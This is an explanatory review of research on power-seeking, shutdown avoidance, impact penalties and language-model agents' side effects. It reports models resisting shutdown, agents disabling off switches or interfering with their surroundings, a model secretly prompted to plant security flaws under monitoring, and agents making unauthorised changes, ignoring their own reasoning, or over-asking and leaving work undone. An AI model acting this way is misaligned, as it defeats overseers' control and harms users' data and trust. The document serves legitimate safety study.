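Training rules out many possible reward functions, so a trained agent's goal isn't a random draw from all of them. But several usually remain, since different goals can call for the same behaviour throughout training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) call the remaining reward functions the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the training situations are optimal. For the CoinRun agent, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

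They then consider an agent that meets a new choice between shutting down and doing something else. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent visited none of the states that it could reach from here during training, so training put no constraint on their rewards.
2. Swapping the rewards of two such states therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another.
3. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swap the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the larger reward again and again, so under the new goal it avoids shutdown.
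4. If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't.

If training is equally likely to instil each goal in the set, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of about n/(n + 1), or 90% when n is nine. The number n depends on how much the agent values the future. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, so a state counts towards n only if the discounted visits to it add up to more than one. With a discount factor of 0.9, that includes any state the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

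Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, which matters a great deal. The parcel robot, for example, loses 0.05 for every step, so if it couldn't reach the parcel, it would do best to shut down at once. The first step of their argument is also hard to satisfy, because a household robot that refused to shut down would normally go back to rooms it already knew from training.

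Agents that shut down in one situation may still do so in a slightly different one. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) considers a setting in which every policy within ε of the best return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. It proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails. For policies such as language models, the paper also proves a limit on how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the setting changes.

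### Is power worth pursuing?

Bostrom infers that an agent will pursue something from the fact that it would help the agent. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

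Gallow then assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, the desires are equally likely to favour either. Among three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. Gallow still finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires unchanged, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The third resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow argues that it is not a general bias towards survival, resources or power. For example, a disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its own life.

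Other philosophers dispute further parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2025) argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

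Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe need the third claim, but much of the evidence offered supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank to get it. An agent with several goals will similarly give up some power when getting it would harm its other goals, unless it cares very little about what happens to people.

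Thorstad argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues suggests agents will resist being switched off, which matters once an agent is already doing something people want to stop, but gives no reason to expect an agent to try to disempower people in the first place. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. Power in their sense also doesn't have to be sinister, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would benefit from being in a better position to do so.

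This objection is effective against the argument for catastrophe, but less so against the worry about side effects, because a robot that evades its owner can keep breaking vases without trying to take over anything.

Thorstad also doubts that future agents will have goals bad enough to make them ignore the harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused, and gave sensible moral reasons, when asked whether it would infect people with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. Turner (2022) had already responded to a similar point in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an agent can know what people want without doing it. A refusal in a conversation shows that the model can recognise the harm, but it is weak evidence of how it would act during a long task.

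### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The share of reward assignments that favour a branch depends on how many lasting outcomes the branch has, and a designer can change that number. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the left exit led to 100 such states and the right exit still led to two rooms, the best outcome would be in Dreamland for 100 out of every 102 assignments of the top reward.

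If the number of states predicts an agent's behaviour, then adding Dreamland solves the shutdown problem. A defender could reply that no sophisticated agent would care which sheep it was counting, so the 100 states should count as one. Thorstad finds this reply plausible but says it abandons the counting argument. If an agent can treat 100 harmless states as equivalent to being off, the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what it would do.

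Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about an agent with a particular goal from facts about permuted goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a counterpart with those values swapped. It doesn't follow that the first person is lucky not to be a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options doesn't make that person more likely to commit a crime. Upbringing made the swapped values improbable, and training could do the same for an AI agent.

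The training-compatible goal set seems designed to meet this objection, because it leaves out goals that training would have penalised. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that all the remaining goals are equally likely, which Thorstad (2026) calls implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose an agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, and then finds an unattended pet albino snake. On their assumption, a goal that favours leaving the snake alone is no more likely than the same goal with the rewards for leaving and stealing swapped. But agents learn about features such as theft and apply what they have learned to new cases, so an agent that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

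Experiments on learned goals support Thorstad here. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents followed from the colours and shapes in their training, so all goals were far from equally likely. But an agent can also consistently learn the wrong behaviour, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Without the assumption that all goals are equally likely, the figure of n/(n + 1) is no longer justified, but that doesn't show that the true figure is low. The agent's behaviour will depend on whether its training included anything like a request to shut down, and Thorstad accepts that including plenty of such requests would be sensible.

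### When people ask an agent to shut down

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, depending on whether they prefer what they expect to happen with the button unpressed or pressed.

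Thorstad replies that a request to shut down also gives the agent information. Suppose the parcel robot expects a return of 0.70 from carrying on and 0 from switching off. Its owner asks it to stop, and it infers a 10% chance that carrying on would cause damage, which it scores at −10. The expected return from carrying on is now 0.9 × 0.70 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.37, so it switches off. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply, just as Thorstad's dog will drop something when asked, even if it would rather eat it.

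Both reasons depend on what the agent's goal includes. If the robot's reward function leaves out the damage, the request gives it no reason to stop, and carrying on is still worth 0.70. Thorstad recognises this and argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to defend the assumption that agents will care so little about people. Likewise, anyone relying on the agent to heed the request has to show that training has taught it to care.

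In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, three of 13 language models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while working on maths problems. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in the same kind of test in a misguided attempt to finish its task, and that it stopped resisting when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority.

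### How much can the thesis predict?

Some defenders of the thesis have tried to argue for it without counting states. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one they prefer. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position widens the range of distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

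Staying on usually gives an agent more power in this sense. An agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, which produces roughly what would have happened if it had been off. Dreamland doesn't obviously undermine this argument, because an agent that stayed on could still go there later.

However, real choices rarely fit the definition, because most actions open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and get the other two with equal probability. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

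| Agent | Utility from ruling one out | Utility from raising one to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants protection against that outcome, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

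*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It derives this from premises about the agent's persistence rather than from a distribution over goals, so Gallow's results about random desires don't apply to it. But the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and the paper concedes that it therefore doesn't predict what an agent will do. A learned habit of obeying instructions could easily outweigh a small incentive to stay on.

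Tarsney thinks the thesis is most useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent that maximises expected utility would find this attractive, unless it already had excellent prospects or the attempt would require sacrificing too much. Tarsney considers even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power more than enough reason to worry. But if future agents have many rivals of similar strength, seeking power will be risky and will close off other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life, so the thesis would be of little use for predicting what they will do.

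## Can an agent be trained to avoid side effects?

Penalising a robot for breaking a vase protects only the vase, and a designer can't list everything else the robot might damage. Early AI researchers called a similar difficulty the frame problem. To reason about an action, a program needs a description of what the action changes and of everything it leaves unchanged, and nobody can list everything that stays the same.

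*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward function into one part for the task and another for the rest of the environment. The first part is relatively easy to specify because designers are building the agent for that task. Most environments already suit the people in them, so much of the second part amounts to leaving things as they are. Designers can therefore penalise change in general instead of writing a long list of specific penalties.

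A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but an agent under such a ban could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

task reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that counts as having no impact, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and λ weights the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for breaking either the eggs or the vase. An agent that earns 1 for an omelette will still break the eggs, but the parcel robot won't break the vase to gain 0.1.

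### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is by how easily the agent can get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, reachability is the best possible chance of ever getting to y. The deviation is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state.

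This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one, so an agent whose task requires one irreversible step has no reason to avoid others. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and pushing it in either direction made the starting position unreachable. The agent took the shorter route, which jammed the box in a corner permanently.

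Relative reachability compares the agent's access to every state, not just the baseline:

d(x, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, |S| is the number of states, x is the current state and b is the baseline. The result is the average loss of reachability. With this measure, the agent pushed the box to the side where the box could still be moved.

Suppose the parcel room has two vases and γ is 1. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all four combinations of whole and broken vases. After breaking one it can reach only two of them, so d is 1/2, and after breaking both it can reach only one, so d is 3/4. The measure now distinguishes one broken vase from two, but not in proportion to the damage. In a room with many vases, the first breakage adds 1/2 to d, the second 1/4 and the sixth only 1/64, so the penalty does little to deter a robot that has already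 broken five. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. They also note that the exact calculation, which covers every pair of states, is feasible only in very small worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how an action affects the agent's ability to do other things. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the one for its task. The agent estimates how well it could do on each auxiliary function, without pursuing any of them, and receives a penalty when an action changes these estimates. Nobody knows the fully correct reward function, but an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one too.

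The 2019 version divides the total change by a scale factor. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use an average:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward and n is the number of auxiliary functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that function. ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

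In the parcel room example, suppose there are four auxiliary functions, one of which rewards the robot for putting flowers in the vase. Breaking the vase cuts the value of that function from 0.8 to 0 and leaves the other three unchanged, so the average change is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. If no other step on either route changes any of the values, the route through the vase scores 0.80 − 0.2λ and the route around it scores 0.70.

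| λ | Through the vase | Around the vase | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Through |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Through |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Either |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Around |

The robot reliably spares the vase only if λ is above 0.5, and it would never spare the vase if none of the four functions depended on it. In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the functions at random rather than choosing them carefully, and five were enough to keep the agent from jamming a crate in a corner of a small world. Random functions can work because a function that gives every state its own random reward almost always depends on whether the vase is broken.

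The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that its owner will switch it off unless it hides. Being switched off would reduce all its auxiliary values to nothing, and hiding would keep them high, so hiding counts as a gain compared with doing nothing. (These values are close to power as defined in the theorems on shutdown.) In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that used doing nothing as the baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The disadvantage of penalising every change is that it also discourages improvements, including gains in ability that could help the agent serve the correct goal.

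### Choosing the baseline

An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes without the agent, so the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Under a relative reachability or AUP penalty with the starting state as the baseline, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

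The inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the current world with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty when the sushi is eaten. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. With the discounted form of relative reachability, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

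In both cases, the agent behaved worse with the penalty than without it. On a scale from 0 (the fault in question) to 1 (the best possible behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, while the agents with these badly chosen baselines scored 0.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues addressed this problem with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. This is the comparison with ∅ in the AUP formula. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline. With this baseline, relative reachability and AUP both avoided interference and offsetting.

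Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the falling vase. The usual solution is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The penalty for the broken vase then applies at the step when the agent drops it.

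### AUP in SafeLife

These tests used tiny worlds, each built to expose one fault. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder environment based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns rewards for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and disturbing one can set off a long chain of changes.

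The side-effect score compares the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode with the positions they would have had without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley stress that this score is only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells because it lost points for disturbing them, and impact penalties are meant to replace specific deductions of that kind.

They first trained agents with no penalty, using a standard method called PPO. The agents became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early on, as they learned to focus on the task, and then stopped falling. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state helped somewhat in static levels. But in levels with spawners, which keep producing new live cells at random, the penalty led agents to destroy the spawners, much as the sushi agent removed the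 dish.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP in SafeLife. The levels have billions of possible states, too many for the random functions used in 2019, so they used a single auxiliary function that a network could learn. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained another network to compress what it had observed into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They did not design the number to track green cells. The table compares the resulting agents with PPO agents that had no penalty.

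| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent penalised for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but it also earned less reward. Near spawners, it usually earned none. AUP's advantage is that it gives only a small penalty for changes the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate it could put back.

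Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the reward. The AUP agents learned faster than the PPO agents, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the AUP agents towards the task. They also found that one auxiliary function worked better than four or eight. They had expected the opposite from the earlier experiments and could not explain the result.

The agents in the table were tested on their training levels. In further runs, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even with its worst settings, AUP caused fewer than PPO. The penalty's weight rose to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at still higher values they stopped moving altogether. The penalty takes effect only as the agent learns, so it doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

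*HarvestBench* (2026) adapts this kind of test to language-model agents. The harm is killing animals, which the task description never mentions, and the agent must use extra fuel to avoid it.

### Preserving future tasks

AUP's auxiliary functions are arbitrary, so it is unclear why preserving them matters. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, a robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns more extra reward the faster it could complete a randomly chosen future task from its current state.

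By itself, this reward brings back the sushi problem, because some future tasks need the sushi. The solution is to credit the agent for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In worlds without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it gives the agent no reason to interfere.

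They also tested a neural network that approximates the calculation. The filter reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. In a puzzle with three boxes that the agent could get stuck, the average number stuck fell from 3 to 1.04. The network was much less reliable than the exact method, which removed every side effect in the worlds small enough for it to run.

The 2020 study also argues against the stepwise baseline that the 2018 study favoured. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With simulated futures, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. AUP would penalise the robot for closing the door, because saving the vase is also a change from the default. If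 the baseline is instead set at the start of the episode, when the vase was safe, the robot has a reason to close the door.

Going back to the starting baseline allows offsetting again, including harmful offsetting. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing a step towards the goal, such as opening the door, and undoing the task's intended result, such as saving the vase on the belt. An agent would need some model of cause and effect to tell these apart. Continuing to reward it for the finished task would discourage it from undoing the result, but would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

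### Calibrated conservatism

All these methods require someone to choose λ in advance. AUP also requires estimates of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which are hard to get for a language model that edits software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of AUP but replaces both the preset λ and these estimates.

Scores from a group of overseers take the place of the Q-values. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a smaller language model asked how suspicious a change to a program looks. There is also a fallback action a₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to somebody else. The penalty for an action a in state s is

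Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an action that the overseers rate as safer than the fallback also incurs a penalty.

The weight λ then changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

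Here ℓ is the harm the action caused, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose η is 0.1, α is 0.10 and ℓ is either 0 or 1. A harmful action raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level only when one action in ten does harm.

This rule leads to a guarantee. Adding up the adjustments over T actions and rearranging gives

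average harm = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

Above some threshold λ*, the penalty outweighs any possible gain and the agent always takes the fallback action. The fallback does no harm, by assumption, so λ then starts to fall. It can therefore never exceed λ* by more than one adjustment, which means that

average harm ≤ α + ((λ* − initial λ)/η + 1) / T

In the example, if λ* is 1 and λ starts at 0, the limit is 21% after 100 actions and 11.1% after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose.

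The proof assumes that the fallback is always harmless, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that somebody measures the harm after each action. Overman and Bayati show that measurement delays, or random errors that average out, weaken the limit only slightly. The guarantee doesn't require good overseers, and poor oversight reduces the agent's usefulness more than its safety. If the overseers' scores barely separate harmful actions from the fallback, λ has to rise further before it blocks the harmful actions, and it blocks many useful ones along the way.

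The main test used 300 real software problems. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough fix, a medium one and a minimal one. The minimal fix served as the fallback. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix with only four randomly chosen files for context.

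| Setting | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm closely followed the target, but with a target of 5%, the system solved only slightly more problems than it would have by always choosing the minimal fix. About half the thorough fixes were clean, so reviewers who could recognise them would have preserved much more of the benefit.

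The method also kept the rate of harm close to its 5% target when conditions suddenly worsened. The researchers raised the share of sabotaged fixes from 20% to 80% partway through, and the rate of harm during that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a method that took a majority vote of the overseers and kept adjusting their passing mark.

A second test used text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical choices. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. A language model decided what counted as a violation, and the fallback was the action it rated as having the fewest violations. The games can therefore be used to test whether the weight adjusts correctly, but not whether the language model missed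 any violations.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a grid world where the risk of harming animals changed with the seasons. A fixed λ made the agent wait too much in winter, when there were few animals to harm. The two methods had nearly equal rates of harm, but the adjustable version earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for ordinary AUP.

The method controls a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The weight falls a little after every harmless action, so during a long safe period the agent takes more and more risks until something goes wrong. This is reasonable if the harm is a minor fault that someone can fix, but the weight rises too late to prevent a harm such as the loss of a company's only copy of its records.

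### Open-ended tasks

Each part of an impact penalty is harder to choose when the task is open-ended. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot, but not for a car on a motorway. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driving agent with the stepwise baseline might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues described a related problem on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

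Someone who knows the task has to supply a safer default, such as following the road. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a person. Delegating by default might suit an office assistant, but it is of little use when nobody has time to answer.

The measure of deviation has to reflect how much a change matters, and size is a poor guide to that. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because it changes how much the plant produces without distinguishing one kind of waste from another. Designers could choose auxiliary functions that depend on toxicity, but then they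 would again have to list the things they care about.

Agents that use software tools have the same problem. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients cannot unread it. They labelled each tool by its effect, counting an action as irreversible if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. They trained small language models on examples in which the agent asks the user before any irreversible action. The models learned to do this with the tools used in training, but the behaviour carried over only partly to new tools. Models that never saw the labels had tied the behaviour to the names of particular tools, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, since "ask before using these tools" and "ask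 before doing anything irreversible" called for the same behaviour in training.

In chaotic environments, almost anything the agent does changes the future, and there may be no good value of λ. Suppose every step the parcel robot takes changes its auxiliary values by 0.1 on average, in addition to the 0.2 for breaking the vase. The four-step route through the vase and the six-step route around it then both have a total change of 0.6. When λ is below 3, the robot breaks the vase, because the penalty is the same for both routes and the shorter one is worth 0.10 more. When λ is above 3, it stands still until time runs out, because the return of −1.00 for doing so is better than the return from either route.

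Even where a good value of λ exists, it may not suit the next task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. The right value also depends on the size of the rewards. In the original parcel room, λ has to exceed 0.5 when each step reduces the reward by 0.05, but only 0.01 when each step reduces it by 0.001. If a designer chose 0.02 after testing the robot with the smaller deduction, the robot would break the vase when the deduction was 0.05.

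## How often do language-model agents cause side effects?

Reading the parcel robot's reward function shows that it omits the vase. A language-model agent doesn't consult a reward function while it works, so researchers study its side effects by giving it tasks and recording what it changes.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent receives an instruction and a description of the screen, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a click or a keystroke. The computer carries out the action, and the agent receives the new state of the screen. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit. Office and coding agents follow the same loop with tool calls, which are structured commands such as "reply to this email". The agent reads the result or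 error message from each call before choosing its next action.

AlphaZero tries out moves in hundreds of simulations before it plays one. A language-model agent usually produces one action at a time, much as AlphaGo's policy network does without search. It can compare a few options in its written reasoning, but no separate step scores them, and the agent can still act against its reasoning. In one test by Shayegani and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure one anyway. A language-model agent's mistakes are also harder to undo, because it often finds out what a command does by running it, whereas a bad move inside a tree search does no harm unless the program plays it.

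### Which changes did the user authorise?

To count side effects, researchers need a rule for deciding which changes the user wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its designers listed the changes that the user had authorised in each task. An impact penalty depends on how much an agent changes, but this rule depends on permission, so a tiny unauthorised change counts and a large authorised one doesn't. In symbols, the unauthorised changes are

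W \ (A ∪ B)

where W is the set of changes the agent made, A is the set that the task authorises, and B covers bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. The backslash means "except for". A program works this out from the record of the agent's tool calls, without relying on another language model's judgement.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software fault. The support system also contains a ticket about the same fault. The only authorised change is a reply to the client, but four of the 11 models also commented on the ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would count these runs as complete successes.

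In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The list of authorised changes is then empty, and the agent should ask which email the user means. Every model had an instruction to ask rather than guess in such cases.

Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

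| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that met the user's goal | 89.2% |
| Runs with an unauthorised change | 15.2% |
| Runs with an unauthorised change visible outside the workspace | 7.6% |
| Runs on ambiguous requests in which the agent made a change without asking | 38.8% |
| Goal-meeting runs with an unauthorised change, all tasks | 12.8% |
| Goal-meeting runs with an unauthorised change, clear requests only | 4.1% |

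The last two rows differ because of how the program scores ambiguous tasks. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every run as successful, even if the agent forwarded an email at random. Ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs counted as both successful and unauthorised. The 4.1% figure is therefore the better measure of how often an agent does what the user asked and also does something unauthorised.

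Qwen 3.5 Plus made unauthorised changes in 25.9% of runs, compared with 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill at the tasks doesn't explain the differences between models, since DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals (87.6% and 88.1%) but had rates of unauthorised changes of 23.9% and 7.5%. Gemini's rate was low, but on 17.3% of the clear tasks it asked an unnecessary question and left the work undone. These figures don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

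Side effects were more than twice as common when the task involved connected records. The rate was 22.1% when the task involved something like a repeating meeting or an email thread, and 21.0% when related records were in different tools, compared with 9.4% when the target stood alone. For example, an agent might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel only one. The designers sorted different tasks into these groups rather than changing only the connections within a task, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

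People don't always agree on which changes a user has authorised. Three annotators judged 106 changes without seeing how the program had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority judgement matched the program's classification on 72 of those. Some of the changes classified as unauthorised are therefore debatable, but few are trivial. On clear tasks that authorised at least one change, 70% of the unauthorised changes affected something the user had not asked the agent to touch at all.

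### Why other studies report different rates

Other studies report rates from 1.5% to more than 80%, mostly because they choose different situations and count different things. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) measured how much the situation matters by changing an agent's surroundings but not its task. The study gave 16 models 618 tasks in simulated apps, such as payment and messaging apps. In the original surroundings, agents caused an irreversible effect outside the task in only 1.5% of runs.

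The researchers then added hazards that an agent might meet in ordinary use. For example, after a user asks an agent to change a password to one the user picked, a relative might email to recommend a different one, or the app might return an error that doesn't show whether the change went through. The table gives the average effect of each hazard, with lost tasks shown as a share of those the model solved without the hazard.

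| Hazard | Tasks lost | Runs with an irreversible effect outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 42.2% | 1.9% |
| A record contains an instruction to do something unrelated | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| A message asks for a change in an app the task doesn't need | 19.3% | 25.2% |
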